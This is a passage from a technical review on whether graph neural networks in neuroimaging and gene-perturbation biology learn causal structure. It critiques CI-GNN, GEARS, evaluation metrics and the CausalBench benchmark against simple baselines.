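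3. Another decoder turns α into a weight for each pair of regions. These weights form the "causal subgraph", and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from it.

The second term is conditional mutual information, which measures how much α reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis for someone who already knows β:

I(α; Y | β) = H(Y | β) − H(Y | α, β)

where H is entropy, in bits. Suppose that a long-distance edge is missing in 80% of autistic participants and 20% of controls, purely because of movement, and that the two groups are equally large. If β carries no information, the edge scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. An edge that differed in the same proportions because of the biology of autism would also score 0.28 bits, so training has no reason to put one in α and the other in β.

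Zheng and colleagues justify the term by Granger causality, which usually means that one time series' past improves predictions of another's future. Their version drops the time order and requires only that α improve the prediction of Y. By that standard, gene B in world 1 causes gene C, although switching B has no effect on C.

Their proof also has an error in its last line, which subtracts H(Y | α, β) from H(Y | α). This gives the information that β adds once α is known, whereas the method maximises the information that α adds once β is known. Swapping the two symbols corrects the algebra, but the result is still about prediction, not causation.

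They also cite a result that the term equals the effect of α on Y under an intervention on β. This assumes a causal model in which α and β influence Y and no hidden cause affects both them and Y. The assumption is reasonable when Y is a classifier's output, because the input determines the output. When Y is a patient's diagnosis, the causation may run the other way, since depression or its treatment could change brain connectivity. The depression data cannot easily show which direction is right, because, as *Dynamic Exploration of Resting-State Brain Attractors Altered in Major Depressive Disorder* notes, the collection lacks uniform treatment records and follow-up scans.

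### CI-GNN's accuracy

Zheng and colleagues tested CI-GNN on about 1,100 people for autism, 1,604 for depression and 184 for schizophrenia. They divided participants randomly, with 10% for testing, and averaged three runs. The table compares CI-GNN with an ordinary GNN (GIN) and a support vector machine, a standard classifier with no message passing. It gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Autism | Depression | Schizophrenia |
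|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 ± 1 | 66 ± 3 | 87 ± 2 |
| GIN | 67 ± 4 | 64 ± 2 | 82 ± 8 |
| CI-GNN | 71 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 | 93 ± 3 |

The two-point lead on autism is weak evidence because each run had only about 110 test participants. The schizophrenia test sets had about 18 people each, so one person's result changes accuracy by more than five points. The published comparison with other graph methods appears to contain a copying error, since four of those methods, including DIR, have identical accuracies, F-scores and standard deviations for autism and depression.

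In a second test, Zheng and colleagues held out each of the 17 sites in turn and compared CI-GNN only with SIB, a method that extracts a predictive subgraph but doesn't aim to find causes. CI-GNN did better at 13 of the 17 sites for each disorder. Its average accuracy for autism was 71%, against 64% for SIB. For depression, the paper's table gives 73% for CI-GNN and 69% for SIB. The paper's text gives 77% for CI-GNN, but the table's figure matches the results for the individual sites.

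These averages count a site with 24 people as heavily as one with 470. Weighted by the number of participants, CI-GNN's accuracy is about 69% for autism and 70% for depression. Its accuracy was only 61% to 66% at the four largest autism sites. The results suggest that CI-GNN relies little on quirks of individual scanners, but they don't show that the causal component is responsible for this, because there are no results for the support vector machine on the same split.

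Other groups have reported both lower and higher accuracy on depression. In *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, a support vector machine and a graph network averaged 61% on two collections, one of which Zheng and colleagues also used. The same models identified a person's sex with 73% to 81% accuracy. The best model in *Classification accuracy of structural and functional connectomes across different depressive phenotypes* reached 60.2% in a British community sample. *Disruptions in Cognitive‐Affective Circuitry in Major Depression Disorder* reports 79.1% using 24 selected connections, and 75% with one site held out at a time.

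The graph may contribute nothing to a GNN's accuracy. *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that logistic regression and other simple models matched the best GNNs on four collections of scans, including ABIDE. It also tested four standard GNNs on graphs with different shares of edges, starting from none, and their accuracy fell as edges were added.

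Their explanation is that each region's input already lists its correlations with every other region. On ABIDE, each list has 200 entries, but the lists vary along only about 26 independent dimensions, so averaging them over neighbours makes the regions look alike. The correlations help predict the diagnosis as inputs to each node rather than as edges. A graph network's accuracy on such data is therefore not evidence that messages along its edges follow real influences.

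### Blood samples and ADHD

Networks trained on blood samples have the same difficulty, with genes in place of brain regions. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, re-examined a graph attention network that classifies people as having attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or not. The data set contains gene activity in the blood of 76 people, 39 with ADHD and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has the diagnosis.

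Each node is a gene, and an edge joins two genes whose activity correlates at 0.6 or more in absolute value, or which a protein-interaction database links. Ali took several precautions against leakage:

- Both twins of a pair always went into the same fold, so the network could not be tested on the twin of someone it had trained on.
- Within each fold, Ali chose the 300 most variable genes, scaled their values and drew the correlation edges using the training participants only.
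- Ali combined the different transcripts (RNA copies) of each gene into one value, because treating them as separate genes had filled the earlier graph with redundant edges.

On one split, the attention network had a ROC AUC of 0.67, and five conventional models scored between 0.37 and 0.53. Ali then repeated the comparison with a plain graph convolutional network over 20 different splits. The attention network averaged 0.624 and the plain one 0.599 (p = 0.049). Even this borderline p-value overstates the evidence, because all 20 splits reuse the same 76 people.

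In a permutation test, Ali shuffled the diagnoses 150 times and retrained the network each time. It averaged 0.613 with shuffled diagnoses and 0.644 with the real ones. About a third of the shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.327).

A graph network trained on shuffled diagnoses should score 0.5. It scored higher because, in each fold, Ali kept the training epoch that did best on the held-out participants, who numbered only about 15. Ali acknowledges this remaining leak. It also undermines the comparison with the conventional models, which had no epoch to choose. A graph network trained on shuffled diagnoses outscored all five conventional models trained on real diagnoses. The study cannot rule out a real signal either, because Ali estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take about 159 people.

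Ali ranked genes by three measures of importance: their attention weights, the loss of accuracy after shuffling a gene's values, and SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution to a prediction. The attention ranking correlated negatively with the other two (−0.35 and −0.22), and its top 20 genes did not overlap with theirs. Many genes with high attention weights tracked markers of several unrelated cell types, so Ali suspects that attention followed something technical, such as the amount of RNA in a sample. Ali calls the disagreement the study's most consequential finding. But the network may have learned nothing about ADHD, so the finding is weaker evidence about attention in networks that predict well.

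An earlier version of the analysis highlighted seven genes from two groups, one involved in immune responses and the other in platelets. Before Ali fixed the leaks, most of the seven were prominent in at least four of the five folds, and removing them consistently lowered the score. Afterwards only one was still prominent, in two folds, and removing two of the seven raised the score. Conventional tests found no gene that differed reliably between people with and without ADHD, whether among all 76 participants, the 44 unrelated ones or the twin pairs. The genes within each group still rose and fell together, so the groups were real, but their link to ADHD was not established.

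### Three grades of causal evidence

Mesinovic and colleagues propose grading methods by how much evidence supports their causal claims:

| Grade | What the method does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causally inspired | Borrows causal ideas for its design, with no causal claim about what it learns | None beyond ordinary evaluation |
| Causally structured | Learns a causal graph or estimates an effect under stated assumptions | Plausible assumptions and agreement with existing knowledge |
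| Causally validated | Claims a previously unknown causal relation | A plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent cohorts, experiments or prospective intervention studies, and sensitivity analysis |

Replication tests whether a relation recurs in other patients. It rules out chance and some local quirks, but not the effects of movement and breathing on scans, which also recur across patients. In a natural experiment, something unrelated to patients' health, such as a rule that changes on a fixed date, determines who receives a treatment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random. Mesinovic and colleagues recommend using both kinds of study as benchmarks for the effects that a model estimates from ordinary patient records.

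Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. One common measure, the E-value, is calculated from a risk ratio RR above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If patients with some brain feature are 1.25 times as likely to develop a disorder, the E-value is about 1.8. A hidden factor could account for the whole association only if its risk ratios with both the feature and the disorder were at least 1.8. The calculation covers only confounding, so it would not have revealed the leaks in the ADHD analysis.

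The grades are useful because they require developers to state what they are claiming. None of the classes of method that Mesinovic and colleagues review reaches the top grade, and they place CI-GNN between the lower two. They also describe two forms of causal-washing: using causal vocabulary for quantities that only measure association, and basing a causal claim entirely on predictive accuracy. They call CI-GNN's approach "causally grounded", but its main term fits the first form, so their standard seems a better guide than that verdict.

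Agreement with existing knowledge, the test for the middle grade, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zheng and colleagues note that CI-GNN highlighted a region called the left rectus in depression, as an earlier study had. But that study also trained a graph network on fMRI correlations, so the two could share the same artefacts. Zheng and colleagues treat the cerebellar connections that other methods highlight in depression as spurious, because the cerebellum mainly controls movement. But when CI-GNN itself highlights connections between the cerebellum and the visual network in autism, they call this a possible discovery. With 6,670 pairs of regions and a large literature, researchers can usually find an explanation for whichever connections a model picks.

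Mesinovic and colleagues give plausibility too much weight when they combine evidence into a score. Their example is the theory that amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, causes the cognitive decline of Alzheimer's disease. They suppose that the mechanism is plausible (+1) and the association replicates (+1), but that genetic natural experiments (−1) and drug trials (−1) find no effect, and that sensitivity analysis is inconclusive (0). The weighted total is

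0.20 + 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.15 + 0 = 0

A neutral score is too lenient. Plausibility and replication would be expected whether amyloid causes the decline or merely accompanies it, so they should not offset the results of experiments that tested the difference. The scoring also gives more weight to replication of a correlation (0.25) than to prospective trials (0.15). Mesinovic and colleagues conclude from the example that clinicians should treat the edge with caution, and that observational evidence isn't enough when interventions disagree with it. A rule that lets a sound experiment override the other items would express that conclusion better than a sum.

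Mesinovic and colleagues point out that a node such as "prefrontal cortex" covers dozens of subregions, so an experiment that intervenes on one of them may not test a claim about the whole. CI-GNN's 116 regions are similarly coarse. If a trial stimulated part of the left rectus and found no change in depression, the region might be irrelevant, or the stimulation might have missed the part that matters.

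## Predicting what happens when a gene is switched on or off

Psychiatric researchers can rarely intervene on a brain connection that a model highlights, but biologists can switch off thousands of genes in cultured cells, one at a time, and record how the rest of the cell responds. They can then test the intervention claim directly by comparing a model's prediction with the recorded response.

### Perturb-seq

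Perturb-seq combines a pooled genetic screen with a measurement of gene activity in single cells. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Researchers prepare a mixture of guide RNAs, short molecules that each direct a CRISPR protein to one gene. With CRISPR interference the protein lowers the gene's activity, and with CRISPR activation it raises it.
2. They add the mixture to a dish of cells so that most cells take up one guide, or one chosen pair. Some guides match no gene, and the cells that take those up serve as controls.
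3. They sequence the RNA in each cell, which shows both which guide the cell received and how active its genes are.

Which guide a cell takes up is largely random, so the cell's earlier state has little influence on which gene gets switched. As with do(X = 0) in the three-gene example, this cuts the arrows into the switched gene. The average difference between cells with a given guide and control cells therefore estimates the effect of an intervention. The match to do(X = 0) is imperfect because interference lowers a gene's activity without setting it to a chosen value, and some guides fail. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can only compare groups of cells. A group's average is noisy when few cells carry the guide.

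Most of the studies here use the same few data sets, each named after the first author of the original experiment. The Norman data come from activating 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The Replogle data come from interference with more than 2,000 genes in K562 cells and, separately, in RPE1, a line of retinal cells. The Adamson data come from interference with 86 genes in K562 cells.

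Training a model on such data avoids the ambiguity between worlds 1 and 2, because the experiments show what happens when someone switches gene B on or off. Predicting the effects of interventions that nobody has tried is still difficult. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, and just 102 of them form 5,151 pairs.

### How GEARS works

Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, introduced a GNN for this task. Its input is the name of one or more genes to perturb, and its output is the predicted activity of every gene. It works in five steps:

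1. Each gene starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. GEARS links each gene to the genes whose activity correlates most strongly with its own in the training data, if the correlation passes a threshold. A GNN passes messages over this co-expression graph, which gives every gene u a representation hᵤ.
2. Each gene also has a second embedding, which represents the act of perturbing it. GEARS links genes that have similar entries in Gene Ontology, a database that assigns genes to biological processes. A second GNN passes messages over this graph and produces a perturbation embedding pᵥ for every gene v.
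3. GEARS adds up the perturbation embeddings of the genes to be perturbed and puts the sum through a small neural network. It adds the result to every gene's hᵤ and applies another small network.
4. A separate linear layer for each gene turns its new representation into a first estimate of how much its activity will change. Another network condenses all these estimates into a summary of the whole cell, and a final layer for each gene uses the summary to correct the estimate. This allows for secondary effects of one gene's change on another.
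5. GEARS adds the predicted changes to the activities measured in a randomly chosen control cell.

The similarity in step 2 is the number of processes two genes share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one gene belongs to processes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another to processes 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five processes, so their similarity is 0.4. Each gene keeps links to its most similar genes. *Efficient Data Selection for Training Genomic Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting graph has over 9,800 nodes and 200,000 edges.

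Training minimises the error in the predicted gene activities, raised to a power above 2 to give more weight to large errors, which tend to occur in genes that respond strongly. A second term penalises predicting that a gene's activity rises when it falls, or the reverse.

The Gene Ontology graph allows GEARS to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no experiment has perturbed. Suppose the training data include perturbations of gene A but not gene B, and the two are linked in the graph. Training adjusts A's perturbation embedding so that the model reproduces the effects of switching off A. B's embedding takes in messages from A, so the model predicts that switching off B will have partly similar effects.

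Neither graph is causal. Edges in the co-expression graph can be as misleading as the X–Y edge, and an edge in the Gene Ontology graph only means that two genes have similar annotations. An activator and an inhibitor of the same pathway may share most of their annotations, although switching them off has opposite effects. GEARS can therefore predict interventions correctly only if genes with similar annotations have similar effects, and a good score would not mean that its edges match real influences.

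The input also doesn't record whether the experiment raises or lowers the gene's activity, or what state the cell is in, so the network has to learn these from the data set as a whole. GEARS uses the control cell's activities only in step 5, so it predicts the same change for every cell. Roohani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to train GEARS on the cell type they want predictions for.

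### The original results

Roohani and colleagues trained GEARS on single-gene perturbations, 1,092 in K562 cells and 1,543 in RPE1 cells, holding out some of the genes. They compared it with a baseline that predicted no change, a method that spread the effect linearly along an inferred gene network, and CPA, an earlier neural network. On the 20 genes that responded most to each perturbation, GEARS had a 30–50% lower mean squared error. Its predicted changes across all genes correlated with the measured ones more than twice as well.

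On 131 two-gene perturbations from the Norman data, GEARS improved on the alternatives by more than 30%, and by 53% when neither gene had been perturbed in training. GEARS also ranked pairs by how strongly the two genes should interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For four of the five types of interaction, the share of GEARS's ten top-ranked pairs that really showed the interaction was over 40% higher than for the alternatives.

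These tests measured interventional accuracy on held-out interventions, which is a much better design than a random split. Their weakness was the choice of comparison methods. CPA was not designed for genes that nobody had perturbed, and none of the three single-gene comparison methods simply predicted the average effect of the training perturbations.

### Sums, averages and linear models

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared GEARS, CPA and five foundation models (large networks pretrained on data from many cells) with deliberately simple baselines.

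For pairs, they trained the models on the 100 single perturbations and 62 of the 124 pairs in the Norman data, and tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The additive baseline ignores the training pairs and predicts

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y_A and y_B are a gene's average activities (as logarithms) after perturbing A alone and B alone, and y₀ is its activity in control cells. If a gene's activity is 3 in control cells, 4 after activating A and 3.5 after activating B, the prediction for the pair is 4.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. The main measure was the distance between predicted and observed activities of the 1,000 most active genes, but other sets of genes and the correlation on changes gave the same overall result.

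The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, which are one of the main reasons to build a model like GEARS, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined them separately. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, with an expected false discovery rate of 5%. In the example, an observed activity of 4 would be a buffering interaction because it lies between no change (3) and the sum (4.5), while 5.5 would be synergistic.

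None of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline can do reasonably well because buffering was the most common type (2.3% of all combinations, against 0.6% for synergy), and predicting 3 where the sum is 4.5 amounts to predicting strong buffering. The neural models also mostly predicted buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were usually wrong. This seems to contradict the interaction results for GEARS, but Roohani and colleagues ranked whole pairs by an overall score, whereas here a model had to identify which genes respond unexpectedly to a given pair.

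For unseen single genes, the researchers used the Adamson data and the two Replogle data sets. One baseline predicted the average over the training perturbations, whichever gene was perturbed. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is a table with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. W is a small matrix fitted to the data, and b is each measured gene's average over the perturbations. No neural model consistently beat either baseline.

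They then replaced P with numbers derived from the same Gene Ontology annotations that GEARS uses. This linear model did as well as GEARS or better, so message passing and the layers after it seem to have added little to the annotations.

The only approach that consistently beat all the others was a linear model whose P came from other perturbation experiments. For RPE1 cells it used the Replogle data from K562 cells, and vice versa. This suggests that perturbation experiments are more informative about interventions than annotations or unperturbed cells are. But the linear model needs someone to have already switched the gene on or off in another experiment, so this is a different task from the one GEARS was built for.

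The comparison used only four data sets, and the researchers did not remove perturbations that had failed to change their own target. They ran the models mostly with default settings, but they asked the developers to check the code.

### Correlation on totals and correlation on changes

Predicted and observed activities can correlate highly even if a model gets every effect wrong. Suppose four genes have activities of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in control cells, and switching off a fifth gene raises the third from 2 to 3. A model wrongly predicts that the fourth rises from 1 to 2. Its predictions (10, 5, 2, 2) still correlate at 0.98 with the observed activities (10, 5, 3, 1), because the same genes are highly active in both. Predicting no change at all would give a correlation of 0.99. The model's predicted changes (0, 0, 0, 1), however, correlate at −0.33 with the observed changes (0, 0, 1, 0).

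*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) measured this effect for GEARS on 5,000 genes and 509 held-out perturbations from the Replogle K562 data. (This is a different Gao from the one who led the work on CRCG and RWG.) The paper calls the perturbations knockouts, but the experiment used interference. GEARS scored 0.977 on total activity. On changes, it scored 0.076, while always predicting the average change seen in training scored 0.267.

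The low scores are partly due to the data. To fit everything in the graphics card's memory, Gao kept only 30 cells per perturbation. The changes calculated from those cells correlated at only 0.66 with those from all the cells, so even a nearly perfect model could hardly score much above 0.66. The average-change baseline scored 0.251 on the full data, about the same as before, but Gao did not retrain GEARS on them, so GEARS could score higher than 0.076 there. On the Norman data, where activating genes has stronger effects, GEARS scored about 0.55 on changes.

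Over all genes and perturbations, the median size of the changes GEARS predicted was 0.052, close to the observed 0.057. In the typical case, the model mainly mispredicted which genes change and in which direction. Gao also attributes the failure to predicted changes that are too small. This fits the three perturbations with the strongest effects, for which GEARS predicted almost no change in the genes that responded most.

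Several repairs helped. One leaves GEARS unchanged and uses its prediction only to find the 50 training perturbations with the most similar predicted changes. The average of the observed changes for those 50 scored 0.211. Another repair adds a training term that rewards correlation between predicted and observed changes. The table gives results for this second repair, alone and combined with others. The last column shows how many of the 20 most responsive genes a model identified, where guessing would find 0.08.

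| Method | Correlation on totals | Correlation on changes | Directions correct | Top 20 genes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEARS | 0.977 | 0.076 | 52% | 1.19 |
| Average change | 0.986 | 0.267 | 57% | 1.19 |
| GEARS trained on changes | 0.966 | 0.179 | 68% | 1.52 |
| The same, with similar perturbations | 0.982 | 0.217 | 66% | 1.82 |
| The same, also trained on the size of large changes | 0.983 | 0.261 | 77% | 2.73 |

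Even the last version only matched the average change on the main score, though it was clearly better at identifying directions and responsive genes. A plain network trained on changes without a graph scored 0.166, so most of the gain came from the training objective and little from the graph.

To estimate how much a better choice of similar perturbations could help, Gao chose them using the test perturbation's true changes. This scored 0.592, and Gao concludes that GEARS's main weakness is how it represents perturbations, not how it turns those representations into gene activities. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because choosing with the true changes also picks up chance similarities. A similar search elsewhere in the paper, with 25 neighbours, scored only 0.402.

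Three attempts to give GEARS more Gene Ontology knowledge failed. Replacing its embeddings after training improved the correlation by 0.0001. When Gao added the knowledge through a learned gate, training nearly closed the gate. Using the annotations to constrain the embeddings during training cut the share of correctly predicted directions from 50% to 34%. Gao concludes that the annotations are too coarse, because they group genes by function without giving the direction or size of their effects. Alternatively, GEARS may already have learned what it could from its own Gene Ontology graph.

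The paper also claims that what GEARS learns carries over to another type of cell. Models trained on the Replogle K562 data predicted changes in the Norman data, and the version trained on changes scored 0.328, compared with 0.070 for the average change. The paper says the Norman data come from A549 lung cancer cells, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe the cells as K562, the same line as in training, so this was not a transfer between cell lines. The intervention did differ, lowering gene activity in one data set and raising it in the other. That should reverse many effects, so a positive correlation is hard to interpret. The test also covered only eight conditions involving five genes.

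### Effects that most perturbations share

Correlation on changes can also be high for a prediction that ignores which gene was perturbed, because many perturbations have similar effects, for instance when damaged cells stop dividing. Suppose perturbation 1 changes four genes by (−2, −2, 1, 0) and perturbation 2 changes them by (−2, −2, −1, 0). Predicting the average change, (−2, −2, 0, 0), for both gives a correlation of 0.96 with the first and 0.90 with the second, although the average contains no information about how they differ.

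Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, call such shared differences between perturbed and control cells systematic variation. In the Replogle RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells, probably because many perturbations damage the chromosomes and RPE1 cells respond by pausing. Systematic variation also arises when experimenters choose related genes to perturb, as in the Adamson data, whose genes all belong to one part of the cell's machinery for handling proteins.

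To measure it, the researchers calculated how closely the direction of each perturbation's effect matched the average direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The match was 0.76 for Adamson, 0.50 for Norman and 0.32 for Replogle K562. Across ten data sets, this measure correlated at 0.95 with GEARS's score on changes, so GEARS did well mainly where most perturbations had similar effects. The average-effect baseline beat GEARS, CPA and the foundation model scGPT on the score for changes in all ten data sets.

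The shared effects are largely real effects of intervening, so a model that predicts them is partly right. But a biologist choosing which gene to switch off needs to know how the options differ. Systema therefore measures changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the average control cell. In the example, the two perturbations become (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0), and the average prediction becomes all zeros and gets no credit.

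With this reference, every method scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead. GEARS did show some benefit on pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training, where only it and scGPT had non-negative scores. Systema's second measure tests whether a predicted cell profile is closer to the true result of its own perturbation than to the results of other perturbations. On average, the models barely exceeded the average-effect baseline. They did better on some groups of related genes, and scGPT did especially well on genes involved in making proteins.

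### Whether the scores are fair to neural networks

Miller, a co-author of both papers in this exchange, has argued that flawed metrics made neural networks look worse than they are. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traced the success of the average-effect baseline to two features of common metrics. They use control cells as the reference, a problem Systema also found, and they weight every gene equally, although only a few genes respond to most perturbations.

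Weighting every gene equally can give a model that predicts no change a better score than a more useful model. In an invented example, 50 of 5,000 genes change by 1 unit and the rest stay the same. A model that predicts no change has an average squared error of 50/5,000 = 0.01. Another model predicts all 50 changes correctly but is off by 0.15 on every other gene, so its error is 0.022. If the 50 responding genes together get half the weight, the first model's error rises to 0.5 and the second's falls to 0.011.

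Miller and colleagues tested 13 scores on 14 data sets in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025). They judged each score by whether it separates predictions known to be bad, such as the average effect, from predictions known to be good. Mean squared error and correlation on changes from control often failed this check, while weighted and rank-based scores passed. On the scores that passed, neural networks beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline for gene pairs.

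Checking the scores against predictions known to be good or bad is sound, since it doesn't depend on which model wins. But weights based on the observed response hardly penalise a model for predicting changes in genes that don't respond, which would matter to someone looking for side effects. The research comes from Shift Bioscience (2025), a biotechnology company that promotes such models for finding drug targets, so replication by a group with no stake in the result would be valuable. A network that predicts better than the average effect has learned something specific to each perturbation, but not necessarily from a graph.

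*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 scores. On total activity, most correlations exceeded 0.95 and the models differed little. Scores on total activity were highest for weak perturbations, which leave the cell close to its control state, while scores on changes in activity were highest for strong ones. For pairs of genes, additive and linear baselines often beat the neural networks when the training data included at least one of the two genes perturbed alone.

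Li and colleagues explain the disagreements by splitting a cell's activity after a perturbation into its normal state, the shifts common to most perturbations, the effect specific to that perturbation, any interaction between perturbed genes, any dependence on cell type, and noise. Correlation computed on total activity mostly measures the normal state, while other scores are more sensitive to the other components. A model can therefore rank first on one score and low on another without either score being wrong.

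PerturbNet, a generative network, was clearly best at identifying which genes respond. On unseen single genes, its lists of responsive genes overlapped with the true ones by 56% on average, while most other methods did poorly on several data sets. The paper's methods section says that PerturbNet works only for drugs, which contradicts these results. That statement is probably a mistake, because *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* reports tests on the Norman data, where PerturbNet beat both GEARS and a linear baseline across all genes.

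These studies use different linear baselines. The linear model of Li and colleagues has one input for each perturbed gene and no information about how genes resemble one another, so its prediction for a gene absent from training can't reflect which gene was switched. The linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describes each perturbed gene with ten numbers, so it can treat a new gene like similar ones, and it is much harder to beat.

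*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi et al., 2026) identifies a problem with scores that count responsive genes. Many models predict a single average profile for each perturbation, and the evaluation software copies it once for each real cell before testing which genes differ from the controls. The test then treats the copies as independent cells that all agree. With 100 control cells, using 100 copies multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information. In the paper's experiments, 67% of the perturbation-gene pairs tested came out as significant. Increasing the number of genes counted by one common score from 50 to as many as 4,000 changed which model ranked first in 87% of cases.

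They therefore based their own comparison on small numbers of genes, where the problem has little influence. They tested eight methods on six data sets, holding out every perturbation in turn. A random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, performed best overall when given features derived from Gene Ontology. It beat GEARS, which uses the same knowledge in the form of a graph. This also casts doubt on Gao's conclusion that the annotations are too coarse to help. All the methods ran with default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

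*Stable-Shift* (2026) compares models with and without message passing more directly, though on only one benchmark. For genes absent from training, GEARS's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.569 with the observed effects, compared with 0.565 for a plain network that received gene features but no messages from neighbours. Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction and has a maximum of 1.

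## Checking gene-network edges against perturbation experiments

Researchers can use Perturb-seq data to test single edges as well as whole predictions. If a gene network has an edge from A to B, switching off A should change the activity of B. Researchers have applied this check to networks that algorithms infer from gene activity and, less directly, to the graphs that GEARS and similar models receive as input.

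### How CausalBench scores an edge

The main benchmark of this kind is *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022). It uses the Replogle data and keeps only perturbations with clear effects, which leaves 622 perturbed genes in K562 cells and 383 in RPE1 cells. Each cell line has about 11,000 control cells and 150,000 perturbed ones. An algorithm receives the activity of every gene in every cell and, in the interventional setting, the name of any gene perturbed in that cell. It returns a list of directed gene pairs, which CausalBench scores on a held-out 20% of the cells.

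The first score is the mean Wasserstein distance:

average over predicted edges A→B of W₁( B in cells with A switched down, B in control cells )

W₁ is the average distance the values in one group of cells would have to shift to match the distribution in the other. For a gene that is either on or off, it is the difference between the two groups in the share of cells where the gene is on. In worlds 1 and 2, gene C is on in 50% of control cells. Switching B off in world 2 lowers that share to 18%, so the edge B→C scores 0.32. Switching B off in world 1 leaves the share at 50%, so the edge scores 0, although B predicts C equally well in both worlds.

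An algorithm could get a high average by returning only its few safest edges, so the second score measures what the list leaves out. Chevalley and colleagues sample random gene pairs for which the predicted graph has no directed path from A to B. They then compare B's activity in control cells and in cells with A switched down, using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a false negative, and any other as a true negative. The false omission rate is

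false negatives / (false negatives + true negatives)

At a 5% significance threshold, even a perfect graph would score about 5%, because about one in twenty tests comes out significant by chance when there is no effect. The Wasserstein distance is also above zero when there is no effect, because two finite groups of cells always differ a little. A small distance is therefore not evidence of an effect.

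Neither score separates direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose gene A drives M and M drives B, and M and B each copy their driver's state with probability 0.9. Switching A off lowers the share of cells with M on from 50% to 10%, and the share with B on from 50% to 18%. The true edge A→M scores 0.40 and the false edge A→B scores 0.32. Chevalley and colleagues expect direct effects to be stronger, as they are here, but a strong indirect effect can still score higher than a weak direct one.

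### From no gain to a large one

In the first round of CausalBench, experiments on hundreds of genes mostly didn't help algorithms find causes, though they should have. GIES, which uses perturbed cells, did no better than GES, the version of the same algorithm that uses only control cells.

Part of the problem was that most of the algorithms could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so the researchers divided the genes into blocks, ran the algorithm on each block and merged the results. If gene Z drives X and Y but falls in a different block, it becomes a hidden common cause.

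*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a public challenge that the organisers ran next. Mean Difference, the simplest entry, was among the most successful. For every switched gene A and every other gene B, it calculates how much B's average activity differs between control cells and cells with A switched down, then returns the 1,000 or 5,000 pairs with the largest difference. Guanlab trains decision trees to recognise pairs of genes whose activities correlate when control and perturbed cells are pooled. SparseRC fits a linear causal model and assumes that changes in a few genes cause most of what happens in a cell.

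The table gives results from the benchmark's journal version, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025). GRNBoost, which has no causal model, ranks genes by how well they predict one another. A good method has a high Wasserstein distance and a low false omission rate (FOR).

| Method | Uses perturbed cells | K562: Wasserstein | K562: FOR | RPE1: Wasserstein | RPE1: FOR |
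|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | no | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.136 |
| GIES | yes | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.144 | 0.137 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.104 |
| SparseRC | yes | 0.355 | 0.173 | 0.308 | 0.123 |
| Guanlab, 5,000 edges | yes | 0.386 | 0.142 | 0.350 | 0.088 |
| Mean Difference, 5,000 edges | yes | 0.442 | 0.134 | 0.384 | 0.078 |
| Mean Difference, 1,000 edges | yes | 0.590 | 0.169 | 0.712 | 0.129 |

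The improvement is large, but Mean Difference computes nearly the same quantity as the benchmark. It estimates the effect on gene B of perturbing gene A from 80% of the cells, and the benchmark measures that effect in the other 20%. Its high score shows that the effects recur across groups of cells and that the older algorithms had failed to use them. Because the cells are split at random, both groups carry the same perturbations, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a method can find the targets of a gene that nobody has perturbed.

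The organisers acknowledge that the leading entries "do not extrapolate well to interactions lacking interventional data". When they supplied perturbed cells for only a quarter of the switched genes, the score of the 1,000-edge version of Mean Difference fell from 0.712 to 0.431 on RPE1, still far above the older algorithms' scores. But every edge it returned started at one of the genes in that quarter. SparseRC, which can propose edges from other genes, had a smaller drop, from 0.308 to 0.265.

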